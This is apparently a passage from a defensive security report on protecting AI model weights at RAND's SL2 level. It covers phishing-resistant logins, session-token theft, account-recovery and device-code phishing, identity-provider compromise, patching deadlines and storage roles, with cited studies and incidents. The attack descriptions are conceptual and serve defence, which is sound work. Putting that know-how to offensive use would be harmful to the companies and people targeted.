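At AAL2, a service only has to offer a phishing-resistant option. Users can keep using app codes, which a fake site can still relay, so a company's claim to meet AAL2 is weak evidence that it can stop this attack. Federal agencies must also require their own staff to use phishing-resistant logins. AAL3 rules out this attack and is the closest match to the hardware keys of SL2, but it doesn't always require a separate USB device. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the new version requires a key that can't be exported,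 whereas the old one required a hardware-based authenticator, so a suitable security chip inside a laptop can qualify.

### What a FIDO key doesn't stop

A FIDO key protects the login but not the session that follows. It also doesn't help if someone at the company changes how the account logs in, or if the engineer approves the wrong thing on a genuine site.

After login, the browser usually keeps the session token in a cookie. NIST's *Session Management* requires the token to have at least 64 random bits, so nobody will guess it, but an infostealer on the laptop can copy it. The thief can then load the copy into another browser and be logged in without needing the FIDO key. Shorter sessions help a little. If a token is stolen at a random moment, cutting the session length from 24 hours to 12 reduces the average time it keeps working from 12 hours to 6.

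Device-bound sessions are a better remedy. At login, the browser creates another key pair in the laptop's protected hardware. The server issues cookies that last only a few minutes and renews them only if the browser proves that it still has the private key, so a stolen cookie soon stops working on the thief's computer. NIST calls the main specification "emerging", and device-bound sessions work only where both the browser and the website support them.

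Malware that stays on the laptop can get around this too, since it can send its requests from the engineer's own machine. It can also start a login in the background and wait for the engineer to touch the key for another reason. Most USB keys have no screen, so the engineer can't see which login the touch approves. The malware still can't copy the private key out of the hardware. The usual remedy is managed devices, which run software that lets the IT department find, update and control them. The company can then refuse logins from unmanaged computers and from managed ones that are missing updates. This makes malware less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a company might give the few people who handle weights a second machine with no email or web browsing.

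Account recovery is often an easier target than the key itself. Every company needs a procedure for employees who lose their keys, and if the help desk resets a login for any caller who knows an employee's name and date of birth, an attacker can get in without the key. Criminal groups have entered large companies this way. NIST requires notifying the user after every recovery and recommends encouraging users to keep at least two separate ways of logging in. A company that gives each employee two FIDO keys on the first day will have fewer recoveries to handle. For those that remain, it can require an in-person identity check, the manager's confirmation and a waiting period.

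NIST's recovery rules are looser than its login rules. An AAL3 account needs no stricter recovery than an AAL2 account, unless the user went through NIST's highest grade of identity check, which includes an on-site session. In that case, recovery requires a comparison with the fingerprint, face or other biometric recorded at that session. A company could therefore follow the guidelines, require hardware keys for every login, and still have a recovery process weaker than the keys.

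Weaker fallback methods cause a similar problem. A fake site can skip the FIDO option, display a message that the security key isn't working, and ask for a code instead. If the account still accepts codes, the relay attack succeeds. The company has to remove the weaker methods from the account, and a second FIDO key can serve as the backup. It should also require a signature from an existing key before anyone adds a new one. Otherwise, an intruder with a stolen session might register their own key and keep access after the session ends.

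Device-code phishing uses the genuine login page. Televisions and some programming tools can't easily show a login page, so many services let them display a short code instead. The user opens the service's website on another device, enters the code and logs in, and the service then gives the television a token. A criminal can start this process on their own computer and send the code to an engineer, claiming, for instance, that it is needed to join a meeting. The engineer enters the code on the real site and touches their FIDO key, which works because the site is genuine, and the service then gives the token to the criminal's computer.

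The best remedy is to turn this kind of login off, or to allow it only for the few devices that need it. FIDO's method for logging in on one device with a passkey stored on another is better protected. The user scans a code with a phone, which must be within wireless range of the computer. NIST sets the limit at 240 metres, which rules out a criminal in another city.

In a malicious app consent attack, an outside app, such as a note-taking tool, asks for permission to read an engineer's email and files. If the engineer is already signed in and clicks "Allow", the service gives the app its own access token without another login. NIST points out that such tokens can remain valid long after the user's session has ended, so logging out may not end the app's access. Companies can require an administrator to approve every outside app, limit what apps may read, and regularly cancel permissions that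 nobody uses.

### The identity provider

Many of these remedies are settings at the identity provider, which is one reason companies send all their logins through it. Suppose the engineer has logged in there with a FIDO key and now opens the company's code store. The code store sends the browser to the identity provider, which replies with a signed statement called an assertion. The assertion contains the engineer's identity, the time and method of the login, and the name of the application that may use it. The code store checks the signature and opens its own session.

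The code store relies on the identity provider's login, whether strong or weak, and never handles the FIDO key itself. If the identity provider uses FIDO, even an old application that doesn't support it gets a phishing-resistant login, provided the company has disabled the application's own password page. But an attacker who relays one login protected by text-message codes can open every application that relies on the provider. For this reason, NIST doesn't let a session count at a higher assurance level than the login that started it.

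Single sign-on also makes it easier to cancel access. FIDO creates a separate key pair for each site, and a company has no central list where it could cancel them all. NIST recommends single sign-on partly because it leaves fewer keys to remove after an incident.

Sessions are harder to cancel, because the identity provider and each application keep separate ones. If the company closes the engineer's account, a thief with a token for the code store may be able to keep using it until that session expires. Even then, the code store may get a new assertion from a session still open at the identity provider, without anyone touching the key again. The company can link the two so that their sessions end together. It can also require a fresh login for any application that leads to the weights.

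The drawback of this arrangement is that an intruder who controls the identity provider controls almost everything behind it. An intruder with an administrator's account can reset an employee's login and register a new key for it. An intruder with the provider's signing key can forge assertions for any employee and present them directly to the applications. No login takes place, so the company's choice of login method makes no difference. If an outside firm runs the service, an intruder can also get in through that firm's employees or support systems.

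Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the number of administrators very small, giving them device-bound keys and separate machines, and storing the signing key in hardware that makes signatures but never releases the key. An intruder inside the identity provider might still request signatures from that hardware, so a company shouldn't rely on single sign-on alone to protect the weights. It could also require a second person to approve access through a system that the identity provider's administrators can't change.

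### Credentials for programs

Programs access the weights far more often than people do. The servers that answer customers' requests load them at startup, training jobs save new versions, and backup software may copy them. These programs cannot press the button on a hardware key to log in, so giving every employee a FIDO key does not by itself change the credentials the programs use.

Programs traditionally identify themselves with an API key, a long random string they send with each request. By default, a key usually works for anyone who has it, from anywhere, until someone cancels it. Developers tend to paste API keys into scripts, settings files and chat messages, where they can remain for years. The backup program's key in the imagined intrusion was one of these.

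Short-lived workload credentials avoid the permanent key ("workload" is the industry's word for a running program):

1. The cloud platform that starts the program gives it a signed statement of which program it is and where it is running.
2. The program sends this statement to a token service.
3. The token service checks the signature and looks up the company's rules. These might allow a customer-facing server to read one model's weights and nothing else.
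4. The token service issues a token that lasts, for example, one hour. The program repeats the process when it needs another.

The developer then has no lasting secret to leave in a script. A one-hour token that leaks at a random moment works for another half an hour on average, whereas a leaked API key works until someone notices the leak and cancels the key. But an intruder who controls the machine can keep requesting new tokens, much as malware on a laptop can keep using the engineer's session. The company can limit the damage by accepting the tokens only from its own network and giving each program narrow permissions.

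An intruder who can change the code on the customer-facing servers can also steal the weights without stealing a program's credential. The changed code can make the servers read the weights and send them elsewhere, using the servers' own valid tokens. The login of an engineer who can change this code therefore needs protection, even if the engineer has no permission to open the weights. SL2's hardware-key rule covers such code changes too.

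## Measurements and trials of login protection and staff training

The design of a login method determines which attacks can get past it, but not how often criminals try those attacks or succeed. Google and Microsoft have measured this on accounts they run. Both found that a second proof of identity stops nearly all attacks, though Google found that it stops fewer when the attacker has picked the victim in advance. Their data are from 2018 and 2022, so the results describe attacks at that time and may not match current ones.

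### How often a second proof stops an intruder

Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, such as one from a new country. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined about 350,000 of these requests from early 2018 in which a hijacker was trying to log in. Of these, 300,000 went to bots, 50,867 to phishers who had collected passwords in bulk, and 453 to attackers targeting 214 accounts. The table shows the share of requests that each group failed.

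| Extra proof | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the registered phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Authenticator app code | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Two attempts, both stopped |

Bots never produced a code or approved a prompt, but targeted attackers got past about one in four requests for a text-message code. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that prompts worked better than text messages because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is logging in, so the user may notice something odd.

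The result for security keys fits their design, but it rests on few cases. The error margin for bulk phishing is 28 percentage points, and two targeted attempts are too few to establish a rate. The 90% figure for prompts is probably too high, because Google counted every request a hijacker didn't pass as a successful defense, even if the hijacker skipped it to try another kind of proof. Targeted attackers skipped 43% of prompts, and some of them may have got in with a text-message code instead. Those who failed faced up to 12 requests before giving up.

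Google studied consumer accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied the business accounts that Microsoft manages for other organisations, which are closer to what an AI company uses. Between April and September 2022, Microsoft's specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity. They confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with MFA and 15,195 of accounts without it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many takeovers there had been in total. They arrived at 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of accounts without it, which gives

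risk reduction = 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%.

This figure depends heavily on the scaling. The number of takeovers that specialists confirmed differs by a factor of ten between the two groups, while the estimated totals, 59,414 and about 7.1 million, differ by a factor of nearly 120. The organisations also chose whether to use MFA, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways. All six authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service they evaluated.

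Meyer and colleagues also studied 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had tried a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, app codes in 0.99% and app notifications in 0.97%. They give no separate figure for hardware keys. They describe the 98.56% as a reduction in risk, but it is the share of attacks that failed, as there was no comparison group without MFA.

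The two studies provide little evidence about stolen session tokens. A thief with a working token may never have to log in, so Google's method would miss the theft. Microsoft's reviewers may have caught some cases, but they didn't report them separately.

### One phishing campaign, two companies

In the summer of 2022, criminals sent employees of many technology companies text messages with links to fake copies of their employers' login pages. In *0ktapus campaign*, the security company Group-IB identified 136 victim organisations and 9,931 stolen logins, 5,441 of which included an MFA code. The targets included Twilio, whose software other companies use to send messages and make calls, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Both used the identity provider Okta, and employees at both typed their passwords into the fake page. The attackers got into Twilio but not Cloudflare, which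 required a FIDO2 key for every application.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of messages sent to current and former employees from mid-July. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the intruders active on 9 August. By then they had used internal tools to reach data on 209 customers and had added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. The break-in therefore weakened the second login factor those users relied on for other services.

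At least 76 Cloudflare employees received phishing messages within a minute on 20 July, and three entered their passwords on a fake login page. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site, also reported that the intercepted logins showed at least three Cloudflare employees falling for the scam. The page immediately sent each password to the attackers and asked for a one-time code, which Cloudflare's employees did not have. Cloudflare (2022) reports that, according to its logs, the attackers tried to log in with correct passwords but could not get past the hardware key check.

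The companies differed in other ways too:

- **Detection.** Cloudflare's employees began reporting the messages within about a minute. Its security team had blocked the fake site on company devices within three minutes and warned all staff within nine. Twilio took until August to discover the intrusion.
- **Length of the attack.** Cloudflare saw one burst of messages and no further wave before it published its account. Twilio received hundreds of messages, and the same group had probably already tricked one of its employees by phone in June.
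- **Control over sessions.** Every Cloudflare login passed through one system, where the security team could search the records and end sessions.

These differences could explain why an intruder would have stayed longer at Twilio, but they don't explain why the attacker's logins at Cloudflare failed. An attacker can use a relayed code within seconds, so even a three-minute response would have been too late. The failed attempts in Cloudflare's logs are therefore better evidence for hardware keys than the contrast with Twilio is. Twilio doesn't name the second login factor its staff used before the attack, although it compares the attack to others in which criminals collected one-time codes. After the attack, it gave all employees FIDO2 keys.

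The fake page was set to download a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely once the victim entered the code, and the key would not have stopped this. No Cloudflare employee got that far, and Cloudflare believes the security software on its laptops would have blocked the program. Cloudflare sells several of the products it credits with helping.

Criminals still use live relays. *Special Alert*, which the security company Silent Push updated in June 2026, describes fake login pages that criminals operate in real time against single sign-on accounts at more than 100 large companies. That figure counts the companies targeted, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks succeeded.

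### Training and phishing drills

Two large trials have tested programmes very similar to the regular training and simulated phishing that RAND lists for SL2.

The more recent one took place at UCSD Health, a university hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked the link in a test email saw a training page, which was either plain text or interactive, and either general or about that particular email. Those in the fifth group saw only an error message.

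Trained employees clicked on test emails at a rate 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. After adjusting for other factors, such as differences between the emails, Ho and colleagues put the relative reduction at 9.5%. The choice of email had a much larger effect, with 1.8% of recipients falling for a message about a suspended email account and 30.8% for one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

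The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The hospital also required an annual security course. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it almost a year earlier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. The trial recorded clicks but not whether anyone then entered a password. The error message may also have warned some people in the untrained group that something was wrong, which would make training look less useful than it is.

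*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial that measured actions that were more harmful and found a worse result. Over 15 months from July 2019, a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 employees. The trial counted two actions as dangerous: submitting login details and enabling macros (small programs inside a document that can install malware). Employees took a dangerous action on 4.14% of the emails, and a quarter of employees did so at least once.

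The company randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page whenever they failed. This group took 2,730 dangerous actions, while the group without training took 2,155. In a survey afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe. Lain and colleagues suggest that a false sense of security may explain the result, but only 151 people completed the survey. The training was also voluntary, so employees could skip the page. Ho and colleagues cite a later, smaller study by Lain's group in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed again.

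Two other measures in the company trial did better. One, a short warning at the top of a suspicious email, cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998 in groups of equal size. But the company put these warnings only on its own test emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

The other measure was a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if phishers targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the trial, and those who were told their reports were correct reported more. Cloudflare's employees also reported suspicious messages during a real attack.

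Drills may therefore be worth keeping as practice in reporting, but these trials give little reason to expect that the training required at SL2 will prevent many password thefts. Lain and colleagues are unsure whether their findings apply to companies full of IT specialists, as many AI companies are. Even if specialists do better, attackers can also send phishing emails to accountants and recruiters.

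### Why 99% is not enough for one company

Microsoft's 99.22% is an average over hundreds of millions of accounts, most of which are never targeted individually. The difference matters because, in Google's data, text-message codes stopped every bot but only 76% of targeted attempts.

The average also describes the risk to a single account, but an intruder may need only one of the company's accounts. At Microsoft's estimated rates, a company with 2,000 accounts would expect about 20 takeovers in five months without MFA and 0.16 with it. Even with MFA, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 15%, if takeovers are independent of one another and the company attracts only average attention.

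Now suppose that a criminal group targets this company and sends its 2,000 employees links to a fake login page. Let *p* be the chance that an employee who gets a message enters a password, *s* the chance that the group can then get past the second proof, and *n* the number of messages. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful login is

P = 1 − (1 − p × s)<sup>n</sup>.

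For *p*, 4% is a reasonable guess, close to the rate of dangerous actions in the company trial and to the three in 76 at Cloudflare. The table uses several values of *s* from the studies above. The last value assumes that every code the criminals captured in the 2022 campaign would have worked.

| Basis for *s* | *s* | 20 messages | 100 messages | 2,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MFA types, leaked passwords (Meyer and colleagues) | 1.44% | 1% | 6% | 68% |
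| Text-message codes, bulk phishing (Doerfler and colleagues) | 4% | 3% | 15% | 96% |
| Phone prompts, targeted attacks (Doerfler and colleagues) | 10% | 8% | 33% | Over 99% |
| Text-message codes, targeted attacks (Doerfler and colleagues) | 24% | 18% | 62% | Over 99% |
| Share of stolen logins with a code (Group-IB) | 55% | 36% | 89% | Over 99% |

Even in the first row, where MFA stops more than 98% of attempts, one message to each employee gives the group about a two-in-three chance of getting in. A group trying to avoid notice could send 100 messages over five weeks, at 20 a week, well within the several months that RAND allows for an OC3 operation.

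The numbers are rough. Attempts at the same company aren't independent, because one early report can lead the security team to block the fake site for everyone. This would make the last column too high, unless the group sends all its messages at once, as the attackers did at Cloudflare. But a persistent group can learn which messages work, and the hospital's results suggest that a good message could raise *p* several times. The Google and Microsoft values of *s* may also be too low for live relays, since many attackers in those studies probably had a password but no way to ask its owner for a code. A successful login gives the group only one employee's account, and it may still need many more steps to reach the weights.

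Training lowers *p*. With the 9.5% reduction measured at the hospital, the chance of success after 100 messages in the fourth row falls from 62% to 58%. FIDO keys reduce *s* to practically zero for this attack if the account accepts no weaker method. The group would then have to try another attack, such as calling the help desk or stealing a session token. None of these studies measured how often those attacks succeed.

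## Patching deadlines compared with the speed of exploitation

Criminals who can break in through a flaw in the company's software don't need anyone's login. The SL2 deadlines for security updates are 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on the servers that run the company's services. Whether these are short enough depends on how soon attackers start using a flaw and whether companies meet the deadlines.

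### The life of a software flaw

A flaw typically goes through six stages:

1. *Discovery.* The software's maker, an outside researcher or a criminal finds it.
2. *Disclosure.* An honest finder usually tells the maker privately first. When the flaw becomes public, it gets a number in a shared register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).
3. *Patch.* The maker releases an update that fixes the flaw, ideally on the day of disclosure.
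4. *Working exploit.* Someone writes a program that uses the flaw to break in. The patch can help them, because comparing the old and new versions of the software shows what was wrong.
5. *Mass scanning.* Attackers search the whole internet automatically for machines that still run the old version.
6. *Installation.* Each company installs the patch, one machine after another. A machine is open to attack until its turn comes.

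Exploitation can come before a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the maker has found or fixed it, so the maker has had zero days to respond.

No company can fix every flaw at once, but three tools can help it decide which to fix first. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA maintains, lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA set up the catalogue in *BOD 22-01*, an order to federal agencies. Under that order, a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy. *BOD 22-01* also warns against relying on CVSS alone. The base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is using the flaw, and attackers often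 combine several low-scoring flaws.

### How soon attackers start

Google's security researchers found that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, and they estimate −7 days for 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attacks now routinely begin before a patch exists.

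The average can be negative even if attackers start exploiting most flaws after the patch. If they start on nine flaws ten days after the patch and on a tenth 160 days before it, the average is also −7 days. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, bases the report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, which probably involve more skilled intruders than usual.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, publishes the full range of times between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which that first evidence dates from the first half of 2026, drawing on 79 sources that include security companies and VulnCheck's own decoy machines. The time is measured from the day the CVE entry appeared, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses as a stand-in for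 the day defenders learned of the flaw. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the 1H-2026 report.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

No patching deadline could have protected the first victims of the flaws in the top row. But for about 61% of the 2026 flaws, the first evidence of an attack appeared more than a month after publication. By then, a company that met the SL2 deadline would have installed any available patch. The share of flaws first exploited that late is probably lower, because evidence can surface long after an attack. The median delay from publication to first evidence fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in 2026.

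Other samples show faster exploitation. When CISA issued BOD 22-01 in 2021, it reported that attackers had used 75% of known exploited flaws within 28 days of disclosure. VulnCheck's list is much broader, and a third of its 2026 entries concern content management systems, which run many websites. An AI company might not use any of the WordPress plugins that account for many of these entries.

Attackers use only a small fraction of flaws. Garrity puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones at 1.4%. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counted 146 exploited flaws among those published in 2025 with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That was twice the previous year's count, but only 0.8% of such flaws.

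Professional criminals use both old and new flaws. VulnCheck (2026) found few new flaws in the known ransomware attacks of 2025. But 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because somebody was already using them as zero-days. A third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs that used them had probably written their own or bought one privately. The number of public exploits is a poor measure of this danger. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025, but much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

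Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patch, and three more did so afterwards. One profit-seeking group used SharePoint flaws to install ransomware. Fast patching could have stopped the three later groups but not those that started before the patch.

### How long companies take

The best-known figures on patching times come from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to the news site CyberScoop, the 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they completely fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The number of these flaws that the median organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16, according to CISO Platform, a site for security managers.

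Security companies that scan their customers' machines supplied data for the 2026 Verizon DBIR. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes one contribution, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes another, from Qualys, in more detail. The Qualys data contain more than one billion records covering four reporting cycles, each for one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines still had it in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases had no foreseeable fix.

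The same data give a median of only nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, which run until the organisation has completely fixed the flaw. A company can patch most of its machines in a week and still take months over the last few, and an intruder may need only one unpatched machine.

Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies should automate it. Qualys sells tools for this, but its figures do show a much larger workload. Cases involving flaws in CISA's catalogue rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025, companies patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before but a smaller share of the total.

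The 21-day deadline at SL2 is therefore stricter than common practice. If 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, at least as many were open after 21. Qualys also counts from the day CISA lists the flaw, which is often after the patch is released. A company that meets the SL2 deadline on every server does better than most companies in the sample.

### CISA's deadlines

The directive BOD 22-01 generally gave American federal agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. CISA (2026) replaced it in June with BOD 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Agencies must apply the new deadlines by 7 December 2026.

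The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of these factors.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
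|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, public machine | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |
| Listed, internal machine | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Not listed, public machine | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not listed, internal machine | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

CISA allows less time than SL2's 21 days to patch each flaw in the catalogue, but much more time for most other flaws on internal machines. Since attackers use so few flaws, varying the deadlines this way is probably a better use of the same staff than setting a single deadline for all flaws.

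The investigation is needed because a patch closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the recommended steps. Within a day of the listing, staff save evidence from the machine's memory, which would be lost if the machine were switched off, and then install the patch. They spend the second day looking for signs of unauthorised access or stolen data and finish a report by the end of the third.

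Applying the table also takes work. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that CISA had published the necessary ratings for only 45.8% of CVE entries. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, addresses one of the missing ratings by requiring cloud providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless the providers have evidence that it can't.

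### An example with 1,000 servers

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with the same flaw and patches them at an even pace over 21 days. On day *t*, the number still open is

open(*t*) = 1,000 × (1 − *t* / 21).

If an exploit starts circulating on day 5, 762 servers are still unpatched that day, even though the company is on schedule. One way to compare plans is to add up the days each server stays unpatched after the exploit appears, measured in server-days. Under the even plan, the number of unpatched servers falls steadily from 762 on day 5 to zero on day 21, for a total of 762 × 16 / 2, or about 6,100 server-days.

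Now suppose the company ranks its work by known exploitation, and finishes the remaining servers within three days once CISA lists the flaw.

| Plan | Open on day 5 | Server-days at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Even pace over 21 days | 762 | 6,100 |
| Speeds up when CISA lists the flaw on day 10 | 762 | 4,000 |
| Speeds up when CISA lists the flaw on day 5 | 762 | 1,140 |
| Three days from the release of the patch | 0 | 0 |

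With a prompt listing, the ranking removes 81% of the server-days, but it doesn't change the number of servers open on day 5, because the company speeds up only after attacks have begun. Speeding up on day 5 also means patching about 254 servers a day instead of 48, so other updates have to wait. The last plan requires the company to recognise a dangerous flaw before anyone has used it. The company can use CISA's table to do this for flaws that are automatable, give total control and affect public machines.

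The example understates the company's exposure in two ways. First, patching rarely finishes on schedule. At the average rate in the Qualys data, about 350 of the 1,000 servers would still be vulnerable four weeks after the listing. Second, if the exploit had circulated for a week before the patch, all 1,000 servers would have been vulnerable for that week under any plan. Patching in 3 days instead of 21 would then cut the total by about half, from 17,500 server-days to 8,500.

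A group that has chosen this company can also wait for the next flaw. Suppose 16 flaws from the catalogue affect the company in a year, the median in Verizon's sample, and that they arrive at random. If each remains open somewhere for 21 days, the share of the year in which at least one is open is

1 − e<sup>−16 × 21 / 365</sup> ≈ 60%.

With three days per flaw, it is about 12%. Many of these flaws would be on machines the group can't reach, so the real figures should be lower. But even a company that always meets its SL2 deadline gives a patient attacker many chances in a year.

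### Machine-learning software and GPU clusters

AI companies run the usual office and server software, plus software for building and running models. Much of the model software is young, open source, and still changing quickly. Engineers often fix a project to exact versions of dozens of packages because updating one can break another or slightly change the results of an experiment, which gives them a reason to postpone updates.

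Large training runs give companies another reason to delay patches. Thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, may work on one model in step, so the company can't always update a few machines while the rest continue. It may have to stop the whole run, install the patch and restart from the last saved copy. If 10,000 GPUs cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for three hours would cost $60,000, and a company following CISA's catalogue might have to do this several times a year.

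Some tools also come with no login, because their makers expect customers to run them on a closed network. The best-known case is ShadowRay, a series of attacks on Ray, an open-source program that spreads machine-learning work over many computers. Anyone who could reach Ray's control interface could run any code on those computers. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this for months on clusters open to the internet, mining cryptocurrency and collecting passwords and keys. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because its instructions told users to keep Ray on a trusted network. There was no ordinary patch to install, so even a one-day patching deadline would not have helped.

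Garrity identified 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including programs for building models and for spreading work over many machines. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 10 of them. Attackers used two flaws to break into decoys running LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. They collected credentials (probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude), installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. Attacks on decoys don't show how many real companies lost anything. The ShadowRay attackers also took credentials and computing power, and neither case is known to have involved stolen weights. But an intruder who controls a machine that trains or runs a model may be able to read the weights on it.

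Neither LangFlow flaw was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote. The catalogue contained only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws that attackers tried on the decoys in those six months. An AI company that ranks its patches by this list alone could leave its most specialised software until last. It needs a wider source of evidence, or its own rule to patch any publicly reachable AI tool first.

### Exposure, isolation and automatic updates

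A company can often gain more by making a machine unreachable than by patching it sooner. In the example above, suppose strangers can reach only 50 of the 1,000 servers. If the company patches in random order, about 38 of those 50 are still unpatched on day 5. If it patches the 50 first, it finishes them in just over a day with no extra staff. A stranger scanning the internet won't find the other 950, but those servers still need the patch because an intruder who gets in some other way could use the flaw to spread.

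Under CISA's rules, taking a public machine off the internet can extend the deadline for an unlisted flaw from 3 days to 60. FedRAMP lets cloud providers block the route to a flaw instead of fully fixing it. Isolation suits a training cluster, which has little need to accept connections from the public internet. The company can isolate the cluster on the day a flaw is disclosed and patch it when the training run next stops. Isolation would also have stopped the attacks on Ray that came from the internet.

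Some machines, however, must be reachable from the internet, including the devices through which employees connect from home. Google Cloud notes that such devices typically lack the monitoring software that would detect an intruder on a laptop or server. A three-day deadline matters most for these machines.

Automatic updates help most with old flaws on forgotten machines, which criminals have exploited successfully. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam ransomware used flaws that dated from 2010 to 2012, and RAND cites a report that it earned its makers $5.9 million. An intrusion at the password-manager company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the patch came out. A three-day deadline wouldn't have been necessary to prevent either attack. The risk of automatic updates is that they install a tampered version as quickly as a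 good one. A company can limit this risk by installing security fixes at once and delaying other new versions for a week or two.

RAND puts more weight on reducing what can be attacked than on fixing individual flaws when an attacker has deliberately chosen the company. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". But RAND makes reducing the attack surface the main theme of SL3, so a company can complete the SL2 list and still expose far more machines to an intruder than it needs to.

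## Storing weights: permissions, encryption, logs and the time a theft takes

An intruder who takes over an employee's login or breaks in through an unpatched server still has to reach the weights, decrypt them and copy them out. How hard this is depends on how the company stores the weights. At SL2 the company keeps them only on servers, encrypts them, limits who can open them and records every access.

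### A store that meets SL2

Suppose a company keeps a 1 TB model in a commercial cloud provider's data store. The store accepts requests only from the company's internal network. Employees who need the weights work on a server next to the store and don't download anything to a laptop. RAND rules out copying the weights into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", since an ordinary folder lacks the store's protections.

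Every person and program that uses the store has a role, which is a named set of permissions. The two most important permissions are reading the stored files and using the key that decrypts them. The company grants them separately:

| Role | Stored files | Key | Access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Reads and writes its own model | Encrypts and decrypts | While the job runs |
| Customer-facing server | Reads one released model | Decrypts | One hour, renewed automatically |
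| Researcher | Reads one model | Decrypts | One day, on request |
| Backup program | Copies encrypted files | No access | One hour, renewed automatically |
| Storage administrator | Sets permissions on files | No access | One hour, on request |
| Key administrator | No access | Sets permissions on the key | One hour, on request |

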